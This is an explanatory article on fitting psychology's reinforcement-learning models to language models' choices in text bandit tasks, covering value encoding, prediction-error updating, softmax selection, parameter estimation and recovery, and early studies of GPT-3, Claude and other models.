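# Cognitive models of in-context learning: splitting language-model behaviour into value encoding, expectation updating and response selection

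## In-context learning, bandit tasks and the three-part model of choice

Cognitive models of in-context learning are small mathematical models that researchers fit to the choices of large language models to describe how those systems learn from rewards. They come from psychology, where researchers have long used them to study people and animals. A typical one has two to six adjustable parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, one of the first language models that psychologists treated as an experimental subject. Since about 2023, researchers have interpreted the fitted values as describing how a language model learns, such as how far a surprising reward moves its expectations or how consistently it then picks the option with the higher expectation.

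In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its prompt, while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave GPT-3 an instruction with no examples, one worked example, or as many as the prompt could hold, typically ten to a hundred, and let it continue the text. Performance generally rose with the number of examples. Brown and colleagues chose terms that left open whether the model was learning a new task from the prompt or recognising a pattern from its training.

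Much of the early theory of in-context learning dealt with prompts that pair questions with answers. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* for a wider definition that covers any use of earlier observations in a sequence to support later predictions or decisions. This would include using a list of past bets and their payouts to choose the next bet.

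### A bandit task as text

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards and has to learn about them from the outcomes. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use an example with two machines, where one pays out on 20 per cent of plays and the other on 80 per cent. The player doesn't know these rates at the start and can learn about a machine only by playing it, but each play on the worse machine lowers the expected winnings.

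*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) prints its whole prompt for a bandit task, which is only a few lines long. The instructions cast the language model as a space explorer who chooses between Planet X and Planet Y in each round and wants as many gold coins as possible. They add that the chance of finding gold on each planet is unknown at the start. The history then records that the explorer found 100 gold coins on Planet X in trial 1, nothing on Planet X in trial 2 and nothing on Planet Y in trial 3. The prompt ends with a question about which planet to visit in trial 4, followed by the word "Planet", so that the natural continuation is a single letter. The experimenters' program reads the letter, draws a reward for that planet, adds a line to the history and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

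A run is one simulated play of the task, from an empty history to the last trial. Only the prompt carries information from one trial to the next. Wang and colleagues simulated 200 runs of 100 trials each in every condition, using DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5.

Other studies differ in the feedback they give and in how they order the options. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, sent Claude v1.3 to four casinos with two slot machines each, 24 visits per casino in random order, so the history mixed the results of eight machines. In that task they gave partial feedback, listing only the chosen machine's outcome in the history. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave complete feedback, so the prompt also listed what the unchosen machine would have paid. Both groups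 assigned letters to the machines at random and shuffled the order in which the question named them. Wang and colleagues always named X first, and their three models almost always began by choosing X. In the condition with one better planet, that planet was X, so a habit of picking the first-named option would favour the same choices as successful learning, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

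### From outcome to choice

The models that psychologists fit to such data divide each trial into three steps: value encoding, expectation updating and response selection. *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation* uses the terms utility function, value-updating rule and action-selection rule for these steps, while Hayes and colleagues use subjective value function, learning function and response function.

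Value encoding turns a stated outcome x into a subjective value v(x). Many models make the simplest assumption, v(x) = x, without discussing it. But an agent may weigh a loss of ten dollars more heavily than a gain of ten, or treat a payout as good only because the other machine paid less. The relative encoding weight ω measures how much v(x) depends on the other outcomes in the same trial.

Updating uses a rule that Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed for animals that learn that one event, such as a tone, predicts another, such as food. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, followed its spread into research on verbal learning, social psychology, human category learning and even colour aftereffects. The original rule adds up the predictions of all the stimuli present on a trial. The version for bandit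 tasks is simpler and gives each option an expectation Q of its own:

Q ← Q + α(v − Q)

The bracketed term is the prediction error, the subjective value of the outcome minus the expectation held before it. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the expectation. Suppose an option has an expectation of 0.5 and pays a reward of 1, with α = 0.2. The prediction error is 0.5, a fifth of it is 0.1, and the new expectation is 0.6. If the same option then pays nothing, the error is −0.6 and the expectation drops to 0.48. With α = 0, outcomes would change nothing, and with α = 1, the expectation would equal the value of the latest outcome. This α is different from the learning rate engineers use in training a network, which sets the size of the weight changes, because α describes choices made while the weights are fixed. Some models give an agent two learning rates,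 one for outcomes that favour the choice it has just made and a higher or lower one for outcomes that don't.

Response selection turns the expectations into choice probabilities. The usual rule is the softmax:

P(choose i) = exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ)

With two options A and B, this reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))), so only the difference between the expectations matters. The inverse temperature β sets how strictly choices follow that difference. When the choice is between the option that has just risen to 0.6 and another at 0.5, the agent picks the better one with probability 0.52 if β = 1, 0.62 if β = 5 and 0.88 if β = 20. The size of β means little without the scale of the rewards. If rewards were counted in cents instead of dollars, every Q would be a hundred times larger, and β would have to be a hundred times smaller to produce the same choices.

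The word "temperature" can cause confusion, because a language model has a softmax of its own. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the sampling temperature rescales those scores before the program draws a token. The experimenter chooses the sampling temperature, whereas β is estimated from the finished choices and concerns expectations that, as far as anyone knows in advance, exist only in the fitted model. Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 and estimated β each time, with an upper limit of 5. The group estimates of β stayed within 0.02 of that limit in every setting except Gemini-2.5 at a temperature of 2 in the task with one better planet, where β was about 0.93. The sampling temperature can therefore change without a matching change in the estimate of β, but it is hard to say how independent the two are,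 since a limit of 5 would hide any movement above it.

### Repetition and exploration

People do not choose by expected reward alone, and modellers usually account for this by adding terms to the selection step without changing the updating rule. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* compares eight candidate models of how people play a four-armed bandit, formed by pairing two learning rules with four choice rules. For language models, a common added term is a position bias b, which raises the score of whichever option the prompt names first.

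Perseveration is a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its reward. The simplest way to model it is with a fixed bonus for the option the agent chose last. In the earlier example, an option fell to 0.48 after an unrewarded play, with its rival at 0.5 and β = 5. Based on expectations alone, the agent repeats that option 47 per cent of the time. Adding a bonus of 1 to the option's score inside the exponential raises this to 71 per cent without changing the expectations. Wilson and Collins describe a more flexible version, a "choice kernel", which keeps a running record of how often the agent has recently picked each option. It updates this record in the same way as Q, but using choices instead of rewards, and has its own learning rate and inverse temperature.

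Exploration means choosing an option other than the one that currently looks best, and it comes in two forms. In random exploration, the agent sometimes picks a lower-valued option by chance, which a softmax model represents with a low β. In directed exploration, the agent favours options because it knows little about them. Models represent this with a bonus that is larger for options the agent has tried less often.

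The Horizon Task separates random from directed exploration. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, used a version in which people make four instructed plays and then have either one free choice or six. If they played each machine twice under instruction, both are equally informative, and choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. If they played one machine once and the other three times, choosing the machine they played only once counts as directed exploration. Information is more useful when five more choices remain, and people explored more in both ways when they had six free choices. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, had earlier given GPT-3 a text version of the task. It beat the human players overall but showed no sign of directed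 exploration.

### Why psychologists separate the parts

An agent can score badly on a bandit task for several reasons. Yechiam, Busemeyer and colleagues (2004) argued this in *Using Cognitive Models to Map Relations between Neuropsychological Disorders and Human Decision Making Deficits*, using the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay 100 dollars on every card but have occasional large losses, so the player loses 25 dollars per card on average. The other two pay only 50 dollars but have smaller losses, so the player gains 25 dollars per card on average. Patients with many different conditions draw too often from the losing decks, and researchers had tended to conclude that the patients shared one deficit.

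Their model allows three explanations. It encodes a card as

v = W × win − (1 − W) × loss

where W is the weight on gains. Some arithmetic on the deck averages shows what this weight can do. The bad decks win 100 and lose 125 on the average card, the good ones win 50 and lose 25, and the bad decks have the higher average v as soon as W exceeds two thirds. A player like that may learn perfectly and choose with complete consistency, and will still go broke. Another player may weigh gains and losses equally but have a high α, so that a rare large loss fades from the expectation after a few good cards. A third may hold accurate expectations and choose erratically.

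Yechiam and colleagues compared the fitted parameters of ten groups with those of matched controls and found several differences. Long-term cocaine users put more weight on gains. Long-term cannabis users had a higher α, meaning they relied more on recent outcomes. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, combined a high α with erratic choices. Adolescents with Asperger's syndrome paid more attention to losses than their controls did, which should have protected them, but their choices were too inconsistent for them to benefit. These are differences between group averages, and they depend on the model. Yechiam and colleagues note that their result for older adults differs somewhat from an earlier analysis of the same study because they used a different version of the model.

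The same reasoning applies to language models. Two models might each choose the better machine on 70 per cent of trials but have different faults. One may adjust too little after each outcome, while the other may learn fast but keep choosing whichever machine appears first in the prompt. Changing the prompt might correct the second fault but not the first.

### A computation or a summary?

There is a fairly direct reason to believe that people keep something like Q. Each payout disappears from the screen after the player sees it, so whatever influences the next choice has to be in the player's head, and a running expectation is a compact thing to keep there. A language model in a text bandit, by contrast, has the full list of outcomes in its prompt at every trial, and as Binz and Schulz point out, the transformer architecture processes its whole input at once. The model therefore need not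 store any Q between trials.

It does not follow that the fitted model is wrong. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, unroll the updating rule for a model whose expectations start at zero, and find that the expectation equals a weighted sum of past rewards. With any starting value Q₀, the expectation after n outcomes of an option is

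Q = (1 − α)ⁿ Q₀ + Σₜ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵗ vₜ

where vₜ is the subjective value of outcome t. With α = 0.2 the latest outcome has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on down. An option that starts at 0.5 and pays 1, 0 and 1 ends at 0.584, whether one applies the rule three times or reads the list once and adds up the weighted terms. A network could therefore compute exactly the right Q afresh on every trial, from the text alone.

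It could also do something else. A fitting routine will return an α and a β even for a program that just repeats the last rewarded letter and has no expectations at all. Wilson and Collins distinguish a descriptive model, which summarises behaviour but may not explain it, from a mechanistic one, which ties behaviour to the brain. Studies of language models differ in which kind they offer. Schubert and colleagues make the modest claim that the fitted values can offer "a window into the behavior of the agent", while Hayes and colleagues aim for an "interpretable, mechanistic account".

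Of the three steps, selection looks most like a summary of behaviour. Wang and Wilson observe that decision noise, as modellers have defined it, measures how much of the behaviour a cognitive model fails to explain. They had people face the same choice twice, some minutes apart, and found that at least 14 per cent of the apparent noise was a consistent response to something in the display that the model had left out. That share must be far higher in many studies of language models. Hayes and colleagues, Schubert and colleagues, and Binz and Schulz all set the sampling temperature to zero to make the answers deterministic. If the fitted β is still low, the choices depend on something other than Q, perhaps the letters, the word order or the pattern of recent wins, which the softmax treats as noise.

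A more basic doubt about the updating step is whether rewards in a prompt have much effect at all. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) treats improvement in a model with fixed weights as reinforcement learning within the prompt. It cites bandit experiments by Laskin and colleagues in which a network improved even when the best arms were the opposite of those in its training, so memory of the training tasks cannot explain the gain. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the idea on programming problems and a simulated science course. Qwen-3.5-9B improved when it could see its own earlier attempts with their scores, but it improved almost as much when the scores were inverted so that the best attempts had the worst scores. In a further test with six models and a fixed set of earlier attempts, true scores beat both random and inverted ones in only 14 of 360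 model-problem pairs.

That result seriously challenges the idea that this is reinforcement learning, but it transfers poorly to bandits. An earlier attempt at a program contains useful information about how to write the program even without a score, whereas a record that someone chose machine F doesn't show whether F is any good. With a neutrally worded history, four language models available in early 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral) made the best choice on about 75 per cent of training trials in the experiments of Hayes and colleagues. The letters and order were random, so the models must have used the payouts to do this.

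In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) call the mechanisms of in-context learning "still largely unknown" and offer a partial account. In a single transformer block, processing a prompt with its context is mathematically equivalent to processing the prompt without the context after a small change to some of the weights. Context can therefore act like a weight update even though no weights change. However, the equivalence holds for context in general, so it is not specific evidence for an update driven by prediction errors.

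The fitted parameters, such as α and β, may describe steps that the network carries out, or they may only summarise its choices. If the network computes something close to Q, its internal activity should contain a trace of that quantity, and an α fitted on one task should help to predict choices in another. If the fitted model is only a summary, rewording the same task could change every parameter.

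## How the parameters are estimated and checked

Researchers cannot observe α or β, so they estimate them from a list of choices and outcomes by finding the values that make those choices most probable. The first groups to apply this procedure to language models adopted it from psychology almost unchanged.

### The likelihood of a choice sequence

For any given α and β, the three-part model assigns a probability to each choice in a run, based on the outcomes that came before it. The likelihood of the run is the product of these probabilities:

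L(α, β) = Πₜ P(cₜ | earlier choices and outcomes; α, β)

where cₜ is the choice on trial t. Suppose an agent picks A and earns 1, picks A again and earns 0, and then picks B. Both expectations start at 0.5, feedback is partial, α is 0.5 and β is 4. The first choice has probability 0.5, because the two options are level. The reward raises Q_A to 0.75, so the softmax gives the second A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4 × 0.25)) = 0.731. The unrewarded play then drops Q_A to 0.375, below the unchanged 0.5 of B, and the switch to B has probability 0.622. The product of the three is about 0.227.

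Now halve the learning rate and double the inverse temperature:

| Trial | Choice | Reward | Probability if α = 0.5, β = 4 | Probability if α = 0.25, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3 | B | – | 0.622 | 0.562 |
| Product | | | 0.227 | 0.205 |

The likelihoods differ by a factor of only 1.1, even though one agent moves half of the way toward each outcome and chooses fairly loosely, while the other moves a quarter of the way and chooses strictly. After the first reward, A leads by α/2, and the softmax multiplies that lead by β, so the second choice depends only on the product αβ, which is 2 in both columns. After the unrewarded play, A trails by α²/2. The third choice is therefore the first whose probability differs between the agents, and the difference is small. A longer run has more choices that can help distinguish them, but in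 a short or uninformative run, raising α and lowering β can leave the fit almost unchanged.

More data cannot remove a second trade-off, between the overall strength of value encoding and the strictness of response selection. Zhu and colleagues multiply the reward by β before the update, as a "sensitivity" to reward, instead of using β as an inverse temperature in the softmax. If expectations start at zero, the two versions predict exactly the same choices, because multiplying the reward by β makes every expectation β times larger. An agent that values rewards twice as much looks identical to one that chooses twice as strictly. The two steps therefore share a single parameter, and assigning it to one or the other is a matter of convention. Choices can reveal value encoding only where it changes how outcomes compare with each other, as the relative encoding weight ω does.

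### Searching for the best values

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the α and β with the highest likelihood. Programs usually add the logarithms of the choice probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. This gives the same estimates and avoids a product that quickly becomes too small to store. A thousand choices with probability 0.5 each, for example, have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

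With one or two parameters, a program can try a grid of values. With more, it starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to improve the fit, but it may stop at a local optimum instead of the best fit overall. Wilson and Collins advise repeating the search from many random starting points and keeping the best result. They also say that an estimate at the edge of the permitted range often, but not always, indicates a problem.

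Zhu and colleagues explained why these peaks can occur. Their model is "forgetting" Q-learning, in which the expectation of an unchosen option decays toward zero. An outcome from k plays ago has a weight proportional to α(1 − α)ᵏ. Because this is a curved function of α, the fitting problem is non-convex, so a climb can end on a peak that isn't the highest. To avoid this, they first let the weights be any sequence that never increases with age, which ensures that any peak a climb reaches is the highest. Then they look for the α and β whose geometric weights are closest to the fitted sequence.

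Zhu and colleagues tested the two-step method on 1,000 simulated runs of 200 trials for each version of the task. With two options, sampling from the whole range of plausible parameters was the most accurate method, and the others were slightly behind. For the simplest model, sampling took about 1.4 seconds per run, repeated climbing 0.4 and the two-step method roughly 0.1, so the two-step method's advantage is mostly speed. More worryingly, in the largest test, with ten options and 40 parameters, it recovered the parameters less accurately than the other methods, although its predicted choice probabilities were nearly as good. Zhu and colleagues infer that several different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour.

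One way to handle such ambiguity is maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which adds outside information through a prior, a distribution of how plausible each parameter value is before anyone looks at the choices. MAP estimation multiplies the likelihood by the prior and selects the parameter values where the product is highest. Schubert and colleagues used it for Claude v1.3, with priors based on earlier work in people. Their prior for learning rates, a beta distribution with both parameters at 1.1, is nearly flat between 0 and 1. Their prior for β is a gamma distribution with parameters 1.2 and 5. If the 5 is the scale, the distribution peaks at 1, has a mean of 6 and makes large values increasingly implausible.

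β depends on the scale of the rewards, so using such a prior also means assuming something about their size. The slot machines in that task paid 0.5 dollars or nothing.

Hierarchical Bayesian estimation treats each person's α and β as draws from a population distribution, which serves as the prior, and estimates that distribution and the individual parameters together. The less information a person's choices contain, the more the method pulls their estimates toward the group average. This works well when the participants differ from each other but belong to one population.

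Researchers must also decide whether to fit each run separately or pool the runs. Schubert and colleagues fitted every run separately, so 50 runs of their first task gave 50 estimates of each parameter. Hayes and colleagues pooled the 30 runs for each combination of language model, task and prompt and fitted one set of parameters to them by maximum likelihood, resetting the expectations to 0.5 at the start of every run. Their 1,200 runs therefore gave 40 sets of parameters for each candidate model.

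### Choosing between models

A model with more parameters almost always fits better, even when the extra parameters describe nothing real. The Bayesian information criterion corrects for this:

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L̂

Here k is the number of parameters, N the number of choices and L̂ the likelihood at the best-fitting values. Lower scores are better. In the first task of Schubert and colleagues, N is 96, so each extra parameter adds ln 96, or about 4.6 points, to the score. A second learning rate therefore lowers the score only if it makes the observed choices more than 9.8 times (the square root of 96) as probable.

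Schubert and colleagues then converted the BIC scores into posterior model probabilities. If all candidate models were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of model m is approximately

P(m | choices) ≈ exp(−BICₘ/2) / Σᵢ exp(−BICᵢ/2)

If a second learning rate did not improve the fit at all, the penalty alone would give the simpler model a probability of about 0.91. The probabilities also add up to 1 across only the models the researchers included, so a poor model can score 0.99 if the alternatives are worse.

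Pooling runs reduces how much an extra parameter must improve the fit to each run. One of the tasks used by Hayes and colleagues has 60 choices with feedback and 28 without, so 30 runs contain 2,640 choices. An extra parameter then has to improve the likelihood of the whole set by a factor of about 51, or 1.14 per run. In a separate fit to a single run of 88 choices, it would have to improve the likelihood by a factor of 9.4. Pooled comparisons can therefore detect a small but consistent tendency that separate fits would miss, but they will also favour an extra parameter that absorbs a small but consistent error elsewhere in the model.

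### Recovery

To check whether the fitted parameters are meaningful, researchers use parameter recovery. They simulate an agent with known parameters, fit the model to its choices and compare the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a two-machine task with 1,000 trials. They recovered β best when its true value was between 1 and 10. Above that range, agents with quite different values of β behave almost identically. The estimates of α were also worse when β was outside the range.

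How well parameters can be recovered depends heavily on the task and the model. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026), a study of human bandit play, 200 simulated agents with four blocks of 50 trials were enough to recover seven parameters well, both for the population and for individuals. In *BioLLMAgent*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine a learning model fitted to human gamblers with a language model. They call the identifiability of their parameters excellent, with correlations above 0.67 for the core ones. That description seems generous, because at a correlation of 0.67 the true values account for only 45 per cent of the variance in the estimates.

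The least encouraging results come from a very simple task. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) simulated agents choosing between two buttons whose reward probabilities always add up to 1, so a reward from one is equally good evidence against the other. Each agent completed ten blocks of 30 trials. It always decided on the button with the higher expected reward, but then pressed the other one with a fixed probability. This error rate controls how random the responses are, as β does in a softmax model. They simulated 60 agents for each combination of nine learning rates (0.1 to 0.9) and nine error rates (0 to 0.5).

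The error rate was recovered with negligible bias. The learning rate was recovered accurately only when its true value was between about 0.1 and 0.3 and the error rate was below 0.4. When the true learning rate was above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with it and depended mainly on the amount of noise.

The structure of the task explains this failure. If α is above 0.5, the latest outcome outweighs everything before it, so the agent stays after a win and switches after a loss. An agent with α at 0.6 makes the same decisions as one at 0.9, so no fitting method could separate the two. A softmax agent, which chooses with some randomness, would be easier to fit because its choice probabilities vary with the size of the gap between expectations, while a strict maximiser's choices only show which expectation is higher.

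Omitting a choice bias from the model can also make the parameter estimates less accurate. Wilson and Collins simulated agents that preferred one side and fitted them with and without a term for that preference. Without the term, the estimates of both α and β were much worse, because the model could only account for a systematic preference as noise. Hayes and colleagues included a position bias b in their softmax, which guards against this problem.

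Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. Researchers simulate data from each candidate model, fit every candidate to each dataset and count how often the model that generated the data has the lowest BIC. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* (2026) tested two models of human learning this way and recovered the correct one in 104 of 120 datasets simulated from the first model and 101 of 120 simulated from the second.

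Wilson and Collins had less success telling apart five models, which ranged from random button-pressing to a combination of reward learning and a repetition habit. When they allowed very noisy agents, the combined model was the best fit for only 30 per cent of the datasets it had generated. The random model was always the best fit for its own data, but it was also the best fit for much of the data from the others. A researcher who found that the random model fitted best could therefore be only 54 per cent confident that it had generated the data, compared with 97 per cent for the combined model. Raising every inverse temperature by 1 made the models much easier to tell apart.

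### Letting the fitted model play

Recovery tests assume that one of the candidate models is true. Researchers can avoid this assumption with a simulation check, in which they run the fitted model on the task by itself and compare its behaviour with the agent's.

A model can have a high likelihood and still fail to reproduce the agent's behaviour, because the likelihood is computed by predicting each choice from the agent's real history. Wilson and Collins describe a task in which the good option turns bad partway through. A model that repeats recent choices predicts most trials well, since the agent also tends to repeat, and it fits better than a rule that stays after wins and switches after losses. But it ignores reward, so when it is simulated on its own, it does not respond to the reversal that the experiment was designed to study.

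Most failures are less severe. Ostwald and colleagues fitted models to the choices of 60 people who had played their two-button task. For 44 people, the best model was a Bayesian learner, which in this task is equivalent to a prediction-error rule whose learning rate shrinks from trial to trial. For the other 16, it was a rule with a constant learning rate. Simulations from the fitted models matched the average learning curve to within its error bounds, but they did better than the participants in the first few trials and worse after about the tenth. A few participants had begun by trying both buttons more than the model predicted, or by choosing the poorer one, and the fit could match this only by raising the error rate for the whole session. Some later fits to language models have failed simulation checks more seriously.

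### What β means at a sampling temperature of zero

Modellers usually take β to measure how random people's choices are. This interpretation doesn't work for a language model at a sampling temperature of zero, which Schubert and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues used, because the model's choices then have almost no randomness.

If a language model's scores for the two option letters differed by β(Q_A − Q_B), sampling at temperature T would divide that difference by T, and the choices would follow a softmax with inverse temperature β/T. This ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero, so if the cognitive model were correct, the fitted β at zero temperature would be infinite. Any finite value means that some choices went against the fitted expectations.

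Hayes and colleagues rescaled outcomes to run from 0 to 1 and found an average β of 20.2 in the training phase across their four language models from early 2024. A β of 20 implies that about 12 per cent of choices go to the option with the lower expectation when the two expectations differ by 0.1. Sampling noise cannot account for these choices. This β is also well outside the range in which Wilson and Collins could recover the parameter reliably, although the pooled runs provide more data than a single run would.

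The average β fell to 11.3 in the transfer phase, where the language models chose between new pairings of the same options without feedback. A simple explanation is that the fitted expectations predicted choices between new pairs less well than choices between familiar ones. Hayes and colleagues instead suggest a kind of forgetting, but the prompt still contained the whole history of outcomes.

An agent that always picked the machine named first in the prompt, with the order shuffled on every trial, would be perfectly predictable. But its choices would have nothing to do with the rewards, so fitting a model without a position term would give a β close to zero, the value for completely random play.

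The opposite problem arises when an agent never chooses the option with the lower fitted expectation. For example, suppose the language model chooses A every time, expectations start at zero, and payouts are 0 or 1. Q_B stays at zero, so Q_A can never fall below it. Once A has paid out, every increase in β makes the remaining choices more probable. The likelihood climbs toward a ceiling without reaching it, so no finite β is best. The run also provides no usable information about α, because every value strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same ceiling. The three-choice example at the start of this section has the same problem, because both later choices went to the option with the higher expectation and a larger β therefore always fits better.

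A program will still return an estimate, but the bound or the prior determines its value. With an upper limit, such as the 5 that Wang and colleagues set, the estimate ends up at the limit. With a prior, it stops where a higher β would lose more in prior probability than it gains in likelihood. Suppose an agent always chooses the machine with the higher expectation, which stays 0.25 dollars above the other's. Under the gamma prior of Schubert and colleagues, the MAP estimate of β is about 14 after 24 choices and about 19 after 96. The estimate rises only because the run is longer.

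Pooling runs mostly hides this difficulty. A never-switching run gets a finite β when fitted together with runs that contain some contrary choices, but the estimate comes from those other runs.

### Runs are not participants

In a human experiment with 50 participants, the spread of learning rates partly reflects differences between people. Fifty runs of Claude v1.3 all use the same network with the same weights, so at a sampling temperature of zero they differ almost entirely in what the experimenter randomised: the payouts, the letters on the machines and the order in which the prompt names the machines.

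If the cognitive model were right, all these runs would have the same α and β, and the estimates would vary only because each run is short. Extra spread would be evidence against the model, because it would mean that α depends on the labels or on early luck, neither of which should affect it. Comparing the observed spread with the spread in a recovery simulation that uses one fixed set of parameters would test this.

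Hierarchical estimation and significance tests therefore have a different meaning here. The "population" in hierarchical estimation is the set of prompts that the experimenter's program could have produced. When Schubert and colleagues compare learning rates across 50 runs, a small p-value indicates that the difference would probably reappear in further runs of the same language model with the same wording. It gives no information about other language models, and researchers can make it smaller just by adding runs. Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of their prompt on the fitted ω across the 20 combinations of language model and task. This test is harder to pass and more informative, though four language models are still a small sample.

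### Fitting token probabilities

Much of this difficulty comes from reducing each answer to a single letter. Researchers with access to the probability that the language model gave each letter could fit those probabilities directly. In a run that never switches, they could distinguish an agent that gives A a probability of 0.6 from one that gives it 0.99. The log odds of A over B should equal β(Q_A − Q_B) plus any position bias, so β would have a finite value that describes the language model's output.

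Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models a sequence of 100 coin flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and the rest from one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. After each flip, they recorded the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word and rescaled them to sum to 1. They then fitted a Bayesian learner that keeps a running count of heads and tails but multiplies both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. When γ is 1, all flips count equally, and the smaller γ is, the less older flips count.

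Once the discounted counts settle, their total stays at 1/(1 − γ), and each flip moves the prediction by a fraction 1 − γ of the prediction error, so 1 − γ corresponds to the learning rate α used here. The best-fitting values of γ for eight small open models of up to about 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, which corresponds to an α between 0.69 and 0.09. For Llama-3.1-8B, α is 0.12, and for the version trained further to follow instructions, it is 0.53.

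Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster. They compared only three pairs of models, and in one, Mistral-7B, the tuned version forgot more slowly, with an α of 0.09, compared with 0.31 for the untuned version.

The coin task has no rewards or choices, so it covers only the updating step. The fit compares predicted probabilities with token probabilities and needs no β. Extending this fit to bandits would require the probabilities of the option letters on every trial. Researchers can get these from open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, two of the four models that Hayes and colleagues tested. Gupta and colleagues note that closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude do not provide the scores their method needs. One could send the same prompt many times and count the answers, but they warn that this is expensive and that caching or other processing by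 the provider may distort the counts.

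## Learning rates: the first fits to language models, 2023 to 2024

Binz and Schulz, the first psychologists to give a language model bandit tasks, ran the Horizon Task on GPT-3 in a 2023 paper. They summarised its choices with logistic regressions, which measure how strongly features of a trial predict the choice, and did not fit a learning rate. The difference between the machines' average payouts predicted GPT-3's choices, but the number of plays remaining did not. GPT-3 also tended to pick the machine it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz attributed this partly to its training on next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text, such as "Option F", is likely to appear again soon. The learning rates in a fitted model can reflect a habit like this rather than learning, which later became the main objection to this line of work.

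Another of their tasks showed that a simple prediction-error rule would not always be enough to explain GPT-3's choices. GPT-3 chose a spaceship to one of two planets, but the ship went to the other one 30 per cent of the time. On arrival, GPT-3 traded with an alien for treasure or junk. An agent that only keeps a Q for each ship becomes more likely to repeat its choice after finding treasure, whichever planet it landed on. In 200 runs of 20 rounds, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after finding treasure on the unintended planet. This makes sense for an agent that takes into account where each ship usually goes.

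### Fitted parameters as scores

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) used fitted parameters as benchmark scores. They put 35 language models through seven psychology experiments and computed ten measures of behaviour, including a learning rate and an optimism bias. Both came from ten runs of the four-casino task that Schubert and colleagues used, with payouts of 1 dollar or nothing. The learning rate was the α of the ordinary one-rate model. The optimism bias was α+ − α− from a second fitted model, where α+ is the learning rate for outcomes better than expected and α− is the rate for outcomes worse than expected.

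They rescaled every measure so that a random agent would score 0 and the average person 1. They singled out seven well-known models, including GPT-4, Claude 1 and Claude 2. All but Google's text-bison had a very strong optimism bias, and learning rates were generally high. These two scores are hard to reconcile, because if α+ and α− differ, the single learning rate α is a compromise between them that depends on how many wins and losses a run contains.

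Across all 35 models, those with more parameters performed better and made more use of the task's structure in the spaceship task, though Coda-Forno and colleagues could only estimate the parameter counts of closed models. Some models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the weights. On average, the ten measures were 11.7 per cent closer to human values in these models than in those without RLHF. The paper did not report a separate test of how size or RLHF affects the learning rate or the optimism bias.

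A much larger study seems to contradict the RLHF result. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability language models gave to each response the participants made. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with post-trained versions, which are trained further to become assistants or reasoning models. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small.

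Both results can be true, because CogBench compares how language models and people play on average, while the 2026 study tests how well a model predicts a particular person's next response. A model's average learning rate could move closer to the human average while its predictions of individual choices get worse. The models also differ. CogBench covered systems from 2022 and 2023, so its result gives little reason to expect human-like learning rates from current assistants.

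### One win against six losses

Schubert and colleagues examined the two learning rates in much more detail. Their first task copied a human experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues, published in 2017. Each slot machine paid 0.5 dollars with a probability of either 0.25 (bad) or 0.75 (good), and otherwise nothing. Two of the four casinos had one good and one bad machine, the third had two bad ones and the fourth had two good ones. In the third and fourth casinos, neither machine was better, so a lasting preference could come only from luck or habit.

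Schubert and colleagues ran Claude through the 96 visits 50 times with partial feedback. The cognitive model with two learning rates fitted better than the one with a single rate, with an average posterior probability of 0.94. In their February 2024 preprint, they identified the Claude version as v1.3 and reported α+ = 0.87 and α− = 0.10. In the version published that July, they identified it as 1.2 and reported 0.86 and 0.08. Lefebvre's human participants had also learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, but the difference was smaller.

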